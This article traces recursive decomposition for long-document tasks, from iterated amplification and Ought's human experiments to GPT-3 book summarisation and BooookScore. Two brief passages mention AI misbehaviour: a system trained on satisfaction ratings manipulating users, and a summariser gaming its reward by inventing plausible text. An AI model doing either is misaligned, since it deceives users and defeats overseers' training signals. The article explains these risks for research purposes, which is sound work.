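# Recursive decomposition by language models on long documents and holistic tasks

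## Before 2021: the hope that hard tasks can be split into small ones

Recursive decomposition is a method for getting a language model to handle a text or task that is too large for it to take in at once. A program, a person or the model itself splits the material into parts, the model works on each part separately, and a further step combines the results. If the combined results are still too long, the same procedure runs again on them, which makes the method recursive. People have used it to summarise novels, to answer questions about long reports and to divide research among many copies of one model. Between 2018 and 2020, before language models made the method practical, researchers tried it mostly on toy problems and with human volunteers. Some of the trouble that language models later had with it was already visible.

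### The basic terms

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are word pieces that average about three quarters of a word in English. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in during one call, which is a single run of the model on a single input. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used GPT-3, an OpenAI model with a window of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. A 100,000-word novel would fill that window about 65 times.

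The usual remedy is to cut the text into consecutive pieces, or chunks. A leaf task is a subtask that a call does directly on a chunk, such as summarising ten pages. A merge step is a call that takes as input the outputs of other calls, not the original text, so it cannot look up anything the leaf tasks left out.

The simplest arrangement is map-reduce, a term from data processing. *MapReduce* (Dean and Ghemawat, 2004) described how Google's programmers could process very large data sets on many machines. A map function turns each piece of the input into intermediate results, and a reduce function merges the intermediate results that belong together. Counting how often a word occurs on a million web pages suits this method because each machine can count the word on its own pages and the counts can be added up. With language models, the same instruction is applied to every chunk (map), and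 one or more merge steps combine the outputs (reduce). If the text fits in one context window, the alternative is single-pass reading, where the model reads the whole text at once and answers from it.

### A task that splits and a task that resists

Suppose the task is to find the second smallest number in a list too long for one call. One chunk holds 4, 9 and 3, and the other holds 1, 2 and 8, so the right answer is 2. If each worker (a call that handles one chunk) is told to return the second smallest number in its chunk, the results don't contain enough information to find the answer. The workers return 4 and 2, and applying the same instruction to those two numbers gives 4, which is wrong. A merge step that picked the smaller number would get 2, but only by luck. If the 3 were a 0, the workers would still return 4 and 2, but the right answer would be 1.

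If each worker returns its two smallest numbers, the merge step receives 3, 4, 1 and 2, and the second smallest of these is 2. This works for any list, however it is split, because any number among the two smallest overall is also among the two smallest in its own chunk. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a task of this kind, and in its system a separate planning call rewrites the instruction this way before the workers start. No call has to read the whole list, but something has to work out what the whole question requires from each chunk.

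Xu and colleagues also sort the errors of such systems into three kinds, which will be useful throughout:

- Splitting loss (their term is task noise) is what even perfect chunk outputs of the permitted form leave out. With one number per chunk the answer is gone, however careful the workers are.
- Merging loss (aggregator noise) comes from combining the chunk outputs badly, for instance receiving 3, 4, 1 and 2 and answering 3.
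- Reading loss (model noise) covers the errors a call makes on its own input, such as overlooking the 1. These errors tend to grow with the length of the input, so splitting can pay even when the whole text would fit in one window.

In a holistic task, the answer depends on relations among many distant parts of the material. An example is interpreting a novel in which one sister slowly comes to resent the other. She lets a cruel joke pass early on, forgets a birthday some chapters later, and sells the family piano near the end. Someone who has read the whole book takes the sale as revenge. A worker with only the late chapter sees a woman selling a piano, and could reasonably leave the sale out of a hundred-word summary. There is no obvious counterpart here to "return the two smallest". Asking every worker to list signs of resentment helps only if whoever wrote the instruction already knew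 that resentment was the point, and even then a forgotten birthday doesn't look like a sign to a worker that hasn't seen the joke.

### Iterated amplification

Much of the early interest in decomposition came from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. Researchers there were worried about supervision. People train a model by showing it good answers or grading its answers, and either way someone must be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) addressed tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network, that no single person can do or judge. Waiting ten years to see how the transit system turned out is too slow. Training on something easier to measure, such as how satisfied users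 say they are, could produce a system that manipulates users into giving high ratings.

Iterated amplification builds the training signal out of smaller questions. A human expert receives a question, breaks it into subquestions for copies of the current model to answer, and composes an answer from the results. The model then trains to produce that answer directly, without the help. At first the model's replies are random, so the expert effectively works alone, and the model learns to answer questions simple enough to need no help. The expert can then use the model's help on slightly harder questions, the model learns to answer those too, and the process repeats. At each stage the expert working with several copies is modestly better than a single copy, and the model trains to match that improving performance. To save the expert's time, a second model learns to imitate how the expert splits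 questions and combines answers. If all goes well, the result approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the expert.

Christiano and colleagues also considered long documents. Their example is identifying the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. The expert would look at small parts of the document as needed and, they hoped, break the question into pieces that depend on smaller and smaller parts, until each piece depended only on isolated facts. In the example of the resentful sister, it is doubtful that the question can be broken down this far.

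They acknowledged that dividing an interesting problem and solving the pieces independently can be much less efficient than considering it holistically. But they argued that the splitting happens only during training, so the finished model may end up treating the problem as a whole. A map-reduce system, by contrast, splits the text each time it is used, so its answer lacks any information lost in the split.

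The approach depends on a person being able to coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues gave several reasons to expect this. The collaboration needn't be efficient, because a model can still learn from ten copies that do only 10% better than one. The copies can work one after another, which helps with tasks that don't run well in parallel. They have no office politics. Human organisations also often outperform individuals. This last reason seems weaker than the others, because the members of an organisation usually know what the project is about, while a copy answering a subquestion may not be given that information.

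OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a shorter account for general readers, splits the task of defending a network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. Any part of the problem that has to be considered as a whole would fall under the last item. The account also assumes that a person can do the smallest pieces, such as judging whether one line in a log file is suspicious. That assumption is not always safe, because a login at three in the morning may be suspicious only next to another login from a different country.

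The experiments did not test these difficulties. Christiano and colleagues used five toy tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points and 128 links, and replaced the human expert with a fixed algorithm. Each task had a known rule for splitting it and recombining the results. For example, to find where an element ends up after 64 rounds of the same shuffle, one can apply 32 rounds and then 32 more. The method learned almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. It also needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the splitting algorithm per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. These results are good evidence that the training loop is stable. Christiano and colleagues said the experiments provided no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

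### Ought's experiments with people

The untested part of the proposal is called factored cognition. It is the hypothesis that many contributors can do hard thinking together when each does a small piece and knows little or nothing of the rest. Ought, the non-profit that did most to test the idea, has a project page on it. *Factored Cognition* introduces the hypothesis with a thought experiment in which you have fifteen minutes to answer a question and may delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have fifteen minutes each. Every copy gets 100 assistants too, and so on. The aim is to work out which questions you still couldn't answer. If there are few, people could supervise work far too large for them to check as a whole, because they would only have to demonstrate or check small steps. The language models of 2018 were too weak to test this with, so Ought recruited humans.

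In Relay, one of two sets of trials reported by Ought (2018), programmers worked on mathematical programming puzzles from Project Euler. Each had ten minutes on a problem, then left notes and code for the next person. Ninety-eight people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, about 47 hours of work, and solved four. This result is weak evidence about splitting tasks, because only 25 of the problems got five or more attempts, some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone either, and participants passed bugs on to the strangers who followed them. Ought drew no firm conclusion about splitting from the trials.

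The other trials used Mosaic, a web application that arranges questions and subquestions in a tree and shows each participant one node at a time. Seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations met for seven one-hour sessions. In nearly all the sessions, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, generally with 90 seconds per node. They finished only a few, because a question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours. Ought was confident that the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, and called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also said the sessions had probably not reached the hard core of the problem.

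In 2019 Ought switched from having participants split up tasks to having them split up the evaluation of answers. Its *What we do and why* explains that doing any interesting task in tiny pieces required extremely large trees, and that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. A judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album while reading at most 650 characters of text. Two experts had the whole review. One was honest and the other tried to pass off a wrong answer, but neither could lie about quotations. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each started another contest of the same kind with a new judge. These trees also grew large. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never produced an answer to the top-level question. Ought said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

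Ought also made an early attempt to have a language model, GPT-2, do the splitting. Its system broke up questions such as which role the actress who played Martha Alston had in *Finding Nemo*, searched Google for answers to the subquestions and combined the results. It correctly answered about 30% of a set of questions that split fairly naturally into parts.

The last and most careful of the experiments was Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then built a small tree of evidence, with subclaims under the claim and short quotations under the subclaims, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine it. Judges saw only one step of the tree and estimated how likely that step's conclusion was, given the evidence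 for it. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if every step in its tree passed. The analysis covers 49 trees and 2,722 judgments.

Precision in the table below is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the procedure accepted.

| What the judges had | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
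| The claim and quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

With the full trees, the judges accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones. That is better than chance, but the result is not robust. Ought chose the rule for pooling the judgments after looking at the data, and under a different rule accuracy fell to 0.55. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. Ought also could not show from the data that the deeper trees beat the shallow ones, which was the most important evidence for the hypothesis.

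The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages. Under an intermediate pooling rule, the procedure accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. One of these errors is an example of splitting loss with people in place of models. The procedure accepted the false claim that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations mentioned "rich kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit the claim, but Ebert meant immature adults. Remarks scattered through his review make that clear (one of the group is a college graduate), but the second expert had only 200 characters for a rebuttal.

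Other failures happened in combining the subclaims. In one tree, the subclaims established that a film made political statements about China and that the reviewer was pleased to see the film spread despite a ban there. The judges wrongly accepted that he was pleased to see the *political statements* spread, when he was actually pleased because of the film's artistic treatment of history.

Another paragraph describes a film about a woman called Ruth, who suffers one petty humiliation after another until she snaps. Ought observes that no single sentence conveys much about how good the film is, yet the paragraph as a whole is clearly favourable. The sisters' novel poses the same problem, but here short quotations failed on a text only one paragraph long. Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases better but had not tested this.

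The study concluded that stepwise evaluation can tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that the method was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. The conditions probably favored the method, since only the judges worked blind. Ought's own staff wrote the claims, knew the purpose of the study, and had instructions to pick claims that a small tree could support. Each tree came from an expert who had read the entire review.

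In 2021 Wu and colleagues, who took iterated amplification as their starting point for summarising books, cited Ought's work when they called it an open question how far natural tasks can be decomposed. By 2022 Ought had moved on to software and tutorials for writing programs that combine many language-model calls. Language models have since taken over the volunteers' role, on far longer texts, but two questions remain. The first is whether coherence, meaning how well the parts of an output connect logically and read as one account, is lost in cutting, merging or reading. The second is whether something in the system has to take in the whole text, as Ought's experts did with their reviews, or whether enough well-chosen small reports make that unnecessary.

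## 2021: summarizing novels piece by piece

Language models took over the volunteers' role on a large scale in September 2021, when Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. They chose this task because it takes people a long time to supervise. Their labellers, the paid workers who wrote and judged training examples, needed over 12 hours to read a book and more than an hour to summarise it. That was over 50 times as long as one small piece of the job took. The hope behind iterated amplification was that if training on the pieces were enough, people could supervise work they had no time to check as a whole. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presented the project as the first large-scale experiment of this kind.

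### The tree of summaries

A program cuts the book into chunks, where possible at blank lines or chapter ends, and the model summarises each chunk. The program then joins neighbouring summaries, the model summarises the joined text, and the process repeats until one summary remains. Each summary is meant to be five to ten times shorter than its input. The cutting program is not trained and follows the same rules whatever the book is about.

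| Level | Input to each call | Longest output | Calls for an average book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf task | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | about 200 |
| First merge | 10 to 13 leaf summaries | 192 tokens | about 20 |
| Higher merges | 2 to 8 summaries from the level below | 384 tokens | a handful |

According to Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, the 25,433 words of *Romeo and Juliet* became 72 leaf summaries totaling 5,809 words, then 7 summaries totaling 692 words, then a final summary of 116 words. The leaf summaries averaged about 80 words for some 350 words of the play, a mild compression compared with the last two steps, which together cut the length by 98%.

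A passage from the middle of a novel often makes little sense alone, so each call also receives earlier summaries from its own level of the tree, as many as fit in the 2,048-token window. When the model summarises pages 5 and 6, for example, it also receives the summaries of pages 1 to 4, or only the latest of them if they don't all fit. Wu and colleagues tried supplying the preceding pages themselves, but too little of the original text fitted in the window and the results were worse. The added context comes only from earlier in the book, so a call working on chapter 3 has no information from chapter 30.

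The same model writes the summaries at every level. Early on, the team trained separate models for leaf tasks and first merges, but a single model did better. Using one model was also convenient because every task has the same format: earlier summaries, then the text to summarise, then a cue to begin. As a result, the input to the top-level call contains little, apart from the text itself, to indicate that the task is to summarise a whole book rather than another section.

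### Training one call at a time

The model first learned to imitate summaries that labellers had written for sampled points in the tree. Labellers then compared pairs of the model's own summaries of the same input, and a reward model learned to predict which summary they would prefer. The summarising model was trained by reinforcement learning to score well with the reward model. Labellers could compare two summaries about three times as fast as they could write one. When a smaller version of the model was tested on leaf tasks, training on 10,000 written summaries and about as many comparisons gave clearly better results than training on 20,000 written summaries.

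The labellers' instructions listed four criteria: coverage of what matters, accuracy, coherence, and abstraction. Abstraction meant describing larger arcs and themes instead of listing events, and it applied mainly to the higher levels. The aim from the start was therefore to produce a real account of the book.

The order of training mattered because every merge step works on text the model itself wrote. Wu and colleagues began with the leaf tasks at the start of each book, then added the first merge above those leaves, and moved on to the full tree once the results looked reasonable. Each round of training changed the inputs to the level above, so a merge step always faced summaries slightly different from those it had trained on. Further training on leaf tasks alone improved ratings for the first merge, so much of what looks like bad merging may come from the lower-level summaries.

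Two decisions limited what the model could learn about whole books from training. Each call was a separate episode in reinforcement learning, and, in the paper's words, "no rewards propagate to other nodes of the tree". Labellers also judged each summary only against the text that the call had received, which for a merge step was a set of model-written summaries, not the book itself.

In the novel about the resentful sister, the leaf call that omits the forgotten birthday gets a good score, because the birthday is a minor matter in its passage. The last merge step receives summaries without the joke or the birthday, reports the sale of the piano as just a sale, and gets a good score too. The final summary misses the point of the book, but training would not correct any of the calls.

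Labellers can spot some book-level faults from the summary alone. A labeller who has never opened the novel can notice that a summary jumps between unconnected scenes and prefer one that doesn't, so training the last merge could in principle teach the model to write a more connected account. But only someone who knows the book could notice the missing resentment. Factual errors can go unnoticed for the same reason. If a leaf summary gives the wrong name for a murderer, a merge step that repeats the name is accurate by the labellers' standard.

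Wu and colleagues were aware of this. In an appendix, they describe a version they would have preferred, in which the lower summaries are only an aid and both the model and the labeller can check the original text when something seems contradictory. They didn't build it because the model's context window was too short, the software would have become more complicated and the labellers' task would have been harder. Judging each piece against its own input reduced the labellers' work, but it also meant that no labeller could notice when a theme had been lost.

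### The test on forty books

For the final test, the team used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. They were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data, so the model couldn't rely on prior information about them, as it had with older books. When the researchers renamed many of the characters in a Harry Potter book, the model's summary still changed "you-know-who" to Voldemort, even though that character had been renamed. Two labellers read each new book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better.

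The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. OpenAI equates a 6 with the average human summary. On average, the model's summaries scored well below the human ones.

Even a summary that got a 6 overall can leave out a large part of the book. *Dear Edward*, by Ann Napolitano, alternates between the passengers on a doomed flight and the life of the one boy who survives it. The model's summary covers the boy's later life but omits the chapters on the plane. The summary of Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant*, which got a 2, is much worse. In the novel, a girl called Finn dies in a car crash and watches over her family and friends as a ghost. The model's summary has her best friend, Mo, die in the crash, but two paragraphs later Mo is at a wedding, sending someone over to dance with her mother. My best guess is that many passages never name the ghost, so separate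 model calls filled the role with whichever name was nearby.

Ratings for whole-book summaries were also significantly lower than ratings for any single subtask in the tree. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors that accumulate as summaries are merged. Suppose each call passes on a given fact correctly nine times out of ten. In a typical tree the fact goes through one leaf task and three merges, so it arrives intact only about two times in three. Real errors are less regular, since a merge may drop a mistake or build on it. The ratings are also not quite comparable, because the people rating whole-book summaries had read the book, while those rating subtasks saw only the subtask's input. But that difference is part of the finding, because each call can do well when judged against its own input and the final summary can still be a poor account of the book.

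Moving the chunk boundaries at random, with everything else fixed, changed the summaries significantly, so the content of the final summary depended partly on where the program cut the text. The six non-fiction books among the 40 did unusually well, ranking 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th by average rating. Six books are not much evidence, and GPT-3's training data surely contained more about Barack Obama than about the heroine of a new novel, but the result is what one would expect if the method works better on material whose parts can stand alone.

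Training on the full tree gave disappointing results. A model trained only on the first merge and its leaves, roughly the first 5,000 words of each book, summarised whole books about as well as one trained at every level. The last and most heavily trained full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues offer several possible reasons. They had tuned the largest models very little. Leaf tasks made up only about a third of the training tasks, although they are the great majority in actual use. Labellers also agreed with each other less when working from incoherent summaries, so the training signal was worst near the top of the tree, where the model summarises the book as a whole. None of this fully explains the decline, and the team could not rule out a bug or bad luck. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether good training at the top would help.

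### Measuring the last merge

A question-answering test gives a rough measure of what the final merge step loses. NarrativeQA contains questions and answers about books and film scripts, written from their Wikipedia summaries. The team gave a separate question-answering model the generated summaries in place of the book and compared its answers with the reference answers using ROUGE, a family of scores for word overlap. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference is "her sister sold the piano" and the answer is "the sister sold her piano", they share "sister sold piano", which is three of the five words in each and scores 60 out of 100.

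The model scored 21.03 when given the joined summaries from one level below the top, and 18.47, about 12% lower, when given only the final summary. Length confounds this comparison, because the final summary was limited to 384 tokens, while the joined summaries averaged about 719 on another set of books. Even a perfect merge step would have had to drop some answers to fit. The scores also depend heavily on the question-answering model, and the team noticed that many of the questions seemed to belong to the wrong book.

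Retrieving passages from the text worked better for questions like these. A 2020 system by Izacard and Grave, which finds relevant passages and passes them to a reader model, scored 32.0. OpenAI amended its claim about the benchmark after learning of earlier work with better results.

A small experiment in an appendix is more informative than the ROUGE scores. The team ran the tree again with a question added to every call, telling the model to answer it or summarise whatever was relevant. On a sample of 100 questions, the researchers judged that the final output correctly answered 29, against 10 for the ordinary summaries. The model and the tree were the same, so most of the gain probably came from telling each call what to look for. This suggests that much of what the ordinary tree lost was splitting loss, and that knowing the question recovered part of it, just as the instruction "return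 the two smallest" did for the list of numbers. However, this method requires a new run through the whole book for every question. A request to summarise a novel also contains no such question, since finding out what the book is about is the task.

### Where coherence went missing

Wu and colleagues say that their summaries often read as a list of events from the book rather than the coherent account a person would write. This may be merging loss, where the last call has the events but fails to connect them. They thought more reinforcement learning at the top level could in theory fix it, but that would work only if the connections can still be recovered from the summaries below. If the leaf summaries record that a woman quarrels with her sister and later sells a piano, but not why, the fault is splitting loss, and a better merge step could only invent the reason.

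Outside evidence suggests that both happen. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *SNaC*, had three people mark errors in each of 110 book summaries from this system and 40 film summaries from another. They used the joined summaries from one level below the top, which were about 35 sentences long. They found about 30 coherence errors per summary, mostly characters who appear without introduction, references to events the reader has not heard of, and abrupt changes of scene. In a summary of *A Tale of Two Cities*, Miss Manette is about to travel to France to find her father, and then a Mr Darnay is on trial, with no explanation of who he is.

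These texts had not yet gone through the final merge, so some jumps between them are unsurprising. But in each call the model was given earlier summaries and told to continue smoothly from them, and this evidently wasn't enough. Goyal and colleagues also observed almost none of these three errors in stories that GPT-3 makes up from scratch, so the model could write connected prose when it didn't have to summarize a book. This fits the view that splitting the text into pieces caused the errors, though covering a long plot in a few hundred words may be hard for other reasons too. They also found that ROUGE does not penalise incoherence, so the system's record scores on BookSum, a benchmark of book summaries that relies on such measures, are not evidence that its summaries are coherent.

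The other failures that Wu and colleagues describe start lower in the tree. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the leaf call didn't have the rest of the chapter and summarized the request as a marriage proposal. This is mostly splitting loss, since the passage alone is ambiguous. There is also some reading loss, because a careful call could have kept the ambiguous wording, and the labellers' guidelines called for uncertainty to be marked in square brackets, as in "[maybe]". Once "marriage" is in the summary, no merge step can correct it.

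Clues that become important only later, as in a mystery, are a purer case of splitting loss. Even a perfect summary of chapter 3 would leave out an unlocked window if nothing in the chapter made it seem important, and that summary is already finished when the window turns out to matter in chapter 30. A second pass could repair this, because it could use chapter 30 to determine what to look for in chapter 3.

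The hardest case is a theme spread thinly over the whole book, as in the sisters' novel. The paper's own example is a slow buildup of love or resentment. This too is splitting loss, but no single chapter shows what a second pass should look for. Wu and colleagues doubted that better splitting would solve every such problem.

The fault that labellers reported most, confusion between characters, is harder to attribute to one kind of loss. Mistaking who "she" is in a long dialogue is reading loss, but joining ten summaries that each contain an unexplained "she" adds merging loss. The labellers also complained that summaries missed the essence of a book. One summary of Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he was president. The leaf calls are unlikely to have missed such a prominent fact, so it was more likely left out when material was selected for the higher-level summaries.

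### The remedies that people tried later

Ou and Lapata (2025) tested the version with access to the original text fairly directly in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*. They used Llama 3.1 models on 194 novels and 151 sets of court documents, each at least 100,000 tokens long, and gave the merge steps passages from the source alongside the summaries. In a hand check of one novel, 72.7% of the claims in the best version's summary were correct, against 59.1% with plain merging. These percentages would fit a summary of 22 claims, so the difference would be three claims. Adding passages also scored slightly better in an automatic comparison with expert summaries across all the novels, by 45.6 to 42.2. Replacing the summaries with passages gave much worse results, because the passages focused on casual dialogue and scene description.

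This remedy helps with facts that a merge step might garble. It helps less with themes spread thinly through a book, because Ou and Lapata's system selects passages chunk by chunk, before any call has an overview. The forgotten birthday will be selected only if it looks important within its own chapter.

Another suggestion was to let a model learn how to split the task. The paper includes a general procedure in which the model generates one subtask at a time, so each can depend on earlier answers, but the book system divided the text by a fixed method. Researchers pursued this idea in 2025, with planning calls like the one in Xu and colleagues' system and with models that write their own programs for working through a text.

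Later work has also pursued more training at the top, mostly in systems that read a text chunk by chunk and keep a running memory. *MemAgent* (2025) scores only the final answer, so notes are judged by what they contribute to it. *ReSum* (2025) similarly applies one reward for the final answer to every segment of the work, in agents that search the web and periodically summarise their own progress. This shared reward provides the link between levels that the book system lacked. However, a single score after hundreds of steps gives little indication of which note was at fault, so *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025) adds rewards for individual steps.

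*MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed analysis of this problem. It considers a summary z that replaces a full history H, and a target Y, such as the answer to a later question. The paper proves an upper bound on how much performance an agent can lose by working from the summary. The bound grows with the square root of I(Y; H | z), the information about the target that the full history would add beyond the summary. It is zero when the summary has kept everything relevant. A detail dropped at one step is lost unless it comes up again, and the losses add up over the steps.

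Jeong and colleagues therefore reward each update for how well the new summary predicts the target. During training, a separate scoring model has access to the target, but the summariser doesn't. They show that a summariser can earn this reward by making up plausible text that fits the answer, so they add a second reward for staying close to the input. Their system beat ordinary reinforcement learning on reading scientific papers and on long dialogues. The method needs a target during training, however. For a novel, somebody would first have to write down what the book is about, which takes a labeller about 13 hours.

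The last remedy was distillation, which meant using the tree to produce summaries and then training a single model to go straight from book to summary. Wu and colleagues did not pursue it because it needed a very large context window and would have saved little computation, most of which went into the leaf tasks. Three years later such windows existed, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes summarising 8,000-token chunks of long documents, summarising those summaries, and then training a model to produce the result with the full document in its window, which held up to 128,000 tokens. Meta also used the summaries to write questions about the document as a whole. *Scaling Instruction-Tuned LLMs to Million-Token Contexts via Hierarchical Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) likewise uses chunk summaries to make training data for much longer windows.

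Distillation produces a model that has the joke, the birthday and the piano in its input at the same time, but its training examples still come from the tree. If the tree missed the resentment, the model's example of a good summary of that novel omits it too. Whether the model still picks up such themes depends on what else it has learned about reading.

*BooookScore* (2023) merged summaries in the same tree structure but without task-specific training, using newer models that needed only written instructions. This made it practical to summarize many books and count the errors.

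## 2023–2024: merging or updating chunk summaries, and the errors counted

*BooookScore* mainly used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A program prompted it to summarise each chunk, and later to merge several summaries. Yapei Chang and three colleagues summarised 100 books this way for about $580.

Prompting also made it easy to specify at every level that the aim was one summary of the whole story. The 2021 inputs did not include this aim. The new prompts include instructions to introduce each character at first mention, put flashbacks in chronological order, and write as if the summary had been produced in one go. But GPT-4 had not been trained for this task, so its merging was only as good as its general ability to follow instructions.

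### Two ways to combine the chunks

Hierarchical merging uses the 2021 tree but prompts the model instead of training it. Each merge takes as many neighbouring summaries as fit in one call, along with the preceding summary from the same level if there is one. If the context window holds W tokens and the new summary can use up to G, the prompt must fit in W − G tokens.

Incremental updating has no tree. The model works through the book in order and keeps one running summary:

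1. The model summarises the first chunk.
2. It receives that summary together with the second chunk, and rewrites the summary to include whatever matters in the new text.
3. It does the same with each later chunk. Whenever the summary grows past its limit, a separate call condenses it.

The condensing call was necessary because the models kept adding material and seldom removed any, even when the prompt gave a target length. LangChain, a widely used open-source library for building programs around language models, offered both procedures, under the names "map-reduce" and "refine".

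Chang's team expected that updating might handle links between chunks better than merging. In their version of merging, a leaf call on the last chapter has only that chapter to work from, while in updating the same call also has a summary of everything before it, which it can revise in light of the new chapter. Updating is therefore a simple test of whether having one component represent the whole book helps.

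In the novel about the resentful sister, the running summary could in principle still include the cruel joke and the forgotten birthday when the model reads about the sale of the piano, if the condensing calls in between kept them. The prompt for those calls asks the model to remove insignificant details that add little to the overall story. The forgotten birthday fits that description until the piano is sold, so the model may already have removed it.

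### Eight kinds of error

The team bought 100 books published within the previous year, averaging 190,000 tokens, and found no summaries of them online that a model could have memorised. GPT-4 summarised each book both ways, in chunks of 4,096 tokens. Four experienced proofreaders then read the summaries, without the books, highlighted every passage that confused them, and wrote a question about each one, such as "Who is this mysterious man?" They marked 1,193 errors, 840 in the updated summaries and 353 in the merged ones. When the proofreaders checked marks on books they had not annotated, they agreed at least partly with 79.7% of the marks.

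The team sorted the errors into eight types. The table gives the number of errors per 100 sentences.

| Error type | What is wrong | Updating | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, place or thing appears without explanation | 7.30 | 3.71 |
| Event omission | Key details of an event are missing | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | 2.75 | 1.21 |
| Discontinuity | The story jumps in time or perspective | 2.23 | 1.56 |
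| Duplication | The same information appears twice | 2.12 | 1.18 |
| Salience | A detail has no bearing on the main plot | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Inconsistency | Two parts contradict each other | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Language | Grammar or wording is confusing | 0.82 | 0.71 |

In total, updating produced about 22 errors per 100 sentences and merging about 13, a ratio of 1.7. The ratio of raw counts is 2.4, so the updated summaries must also have been longer, at roughly 38 sentences each against 28. The gap per sentence is still large, and it is widest for causal omissions. One would hope for the opposite, since knowing the story so far should help most with explaining why things happen.

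Merging also produced many of these errors. In Janika Oza's *A History of Burning*, an Indian family has to leave Uganda under Idi Amin. Years later, in Toronto, they learn that Latika, a daughter they had lost, may still be alive. GPT-4's merged summary then moves to "an older woman and a young man standing by a lake", who talk about their shared history. The summary doesn't identify them, but they are almost certainly Latika and Hari, apparently her son, who has just gone missing from the family's home. If so, the summary includes the reunion the plot has been leading up to, but readers have to guess that it is a reunion. I suspect the final pages don't name the pair, so the leaf call couldn't either, which would be splitting loss. But the later merge steps had the letter about Latika and Hari's disappearance in their input and still didn't identify the pair, which is merging loss.

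Because an annotated summary cost $15 and half an hour of work, the team also had GPT-4 look for the errors. It receives the definitions of the eight types, two example summaries with 42 annotated sentences, the summary under test, and one sentence from it. It either asks a question about the sentence or answers "no confusion". For a summary S with n sentences s₁ to sₙ, the score is

score(S) = (1/n) × Σᵢ [GPT-4 answers "no confusion" for sᵢ]

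where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A summary of 40 sentences with four confusing ones scores 90%, whether those four contain one error each or several. The proofreaders agreed with 78.2% of GPT-4's marks, about as often as with each other's. The average scores were also close: 82.4 for updating and 90.8 for merging with GPT-4 as the judge, against 82.1 and 89.4 with the human annotations.

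### Why readers liked the less coherent summaries

The four proofreaders also compared the two summaries of each book side by side, without knowing which method had produced each. They preferred the updated summary for level of detail in 83 of 100 pairs and the merged one in 11. They preferred the merged summaries for structure, by 59 to 35, and for logic, by 53 to 38. Overall, they preferred the merged summaries by 54 to 44, a surprisingly small margin given how many more errors the updated summaries had.

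The detail and the errors probably have the same cause. An updating call includes the original text of a chunk and tends to add to the running summary, so names and incidents can go directly from the book into the final summary. In merging, a detail has to survive several rounds of compression. But a summary of a whole novel in a few hundred words has little room to explain each name, so the more people and events it includes, the more often a reader will wonder who somebody is. The proofreaders also judged the summaries without the books, so they could tell that a summary was detailed but not whether the details were true or important.

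The team compared models using the automatic score and smaller chunks of 2,048 tokens. Merging scored higher than updating every time: 89.1 to 82.5 with GPT-4, 84.2 to 67.0 with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 81.5 to 64.5 with Mixtral, a model with downloadable weights. A small Llama 2 model could not do updating. It copied text from the chunks until it hit the length limit, then did not condense it when instructed.

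Anthropic's Claude 2 had a window large enough for chunks of 88,000 tokens. With these, its score for updating rose from 78.6 to 90.9, while its score for merging hardly changed, from 91.1 to 90.3. An average-length book makes 93 chunks of 2,048 tokens but only three of 88,000, so the number of updates falls from 92 to two. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026), which deals with merging retrieved passages, explains why this matters in general. When a system reduces N passages to M one merge at a time, it may rewrite the earliest material up to N − M times. Merging in parallel pairs limits this to about log₂(N/M) rounds. To reduce 93 chunks to one summary, the first method may rewrite the earliest material 92 times, and the second about seven. If each rewrite had a 99% chance of keeping a given fact, a fact from the first chapter would have about a 40% chance of surviving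 92 rewrites and about a 93% chance of surviving seven.

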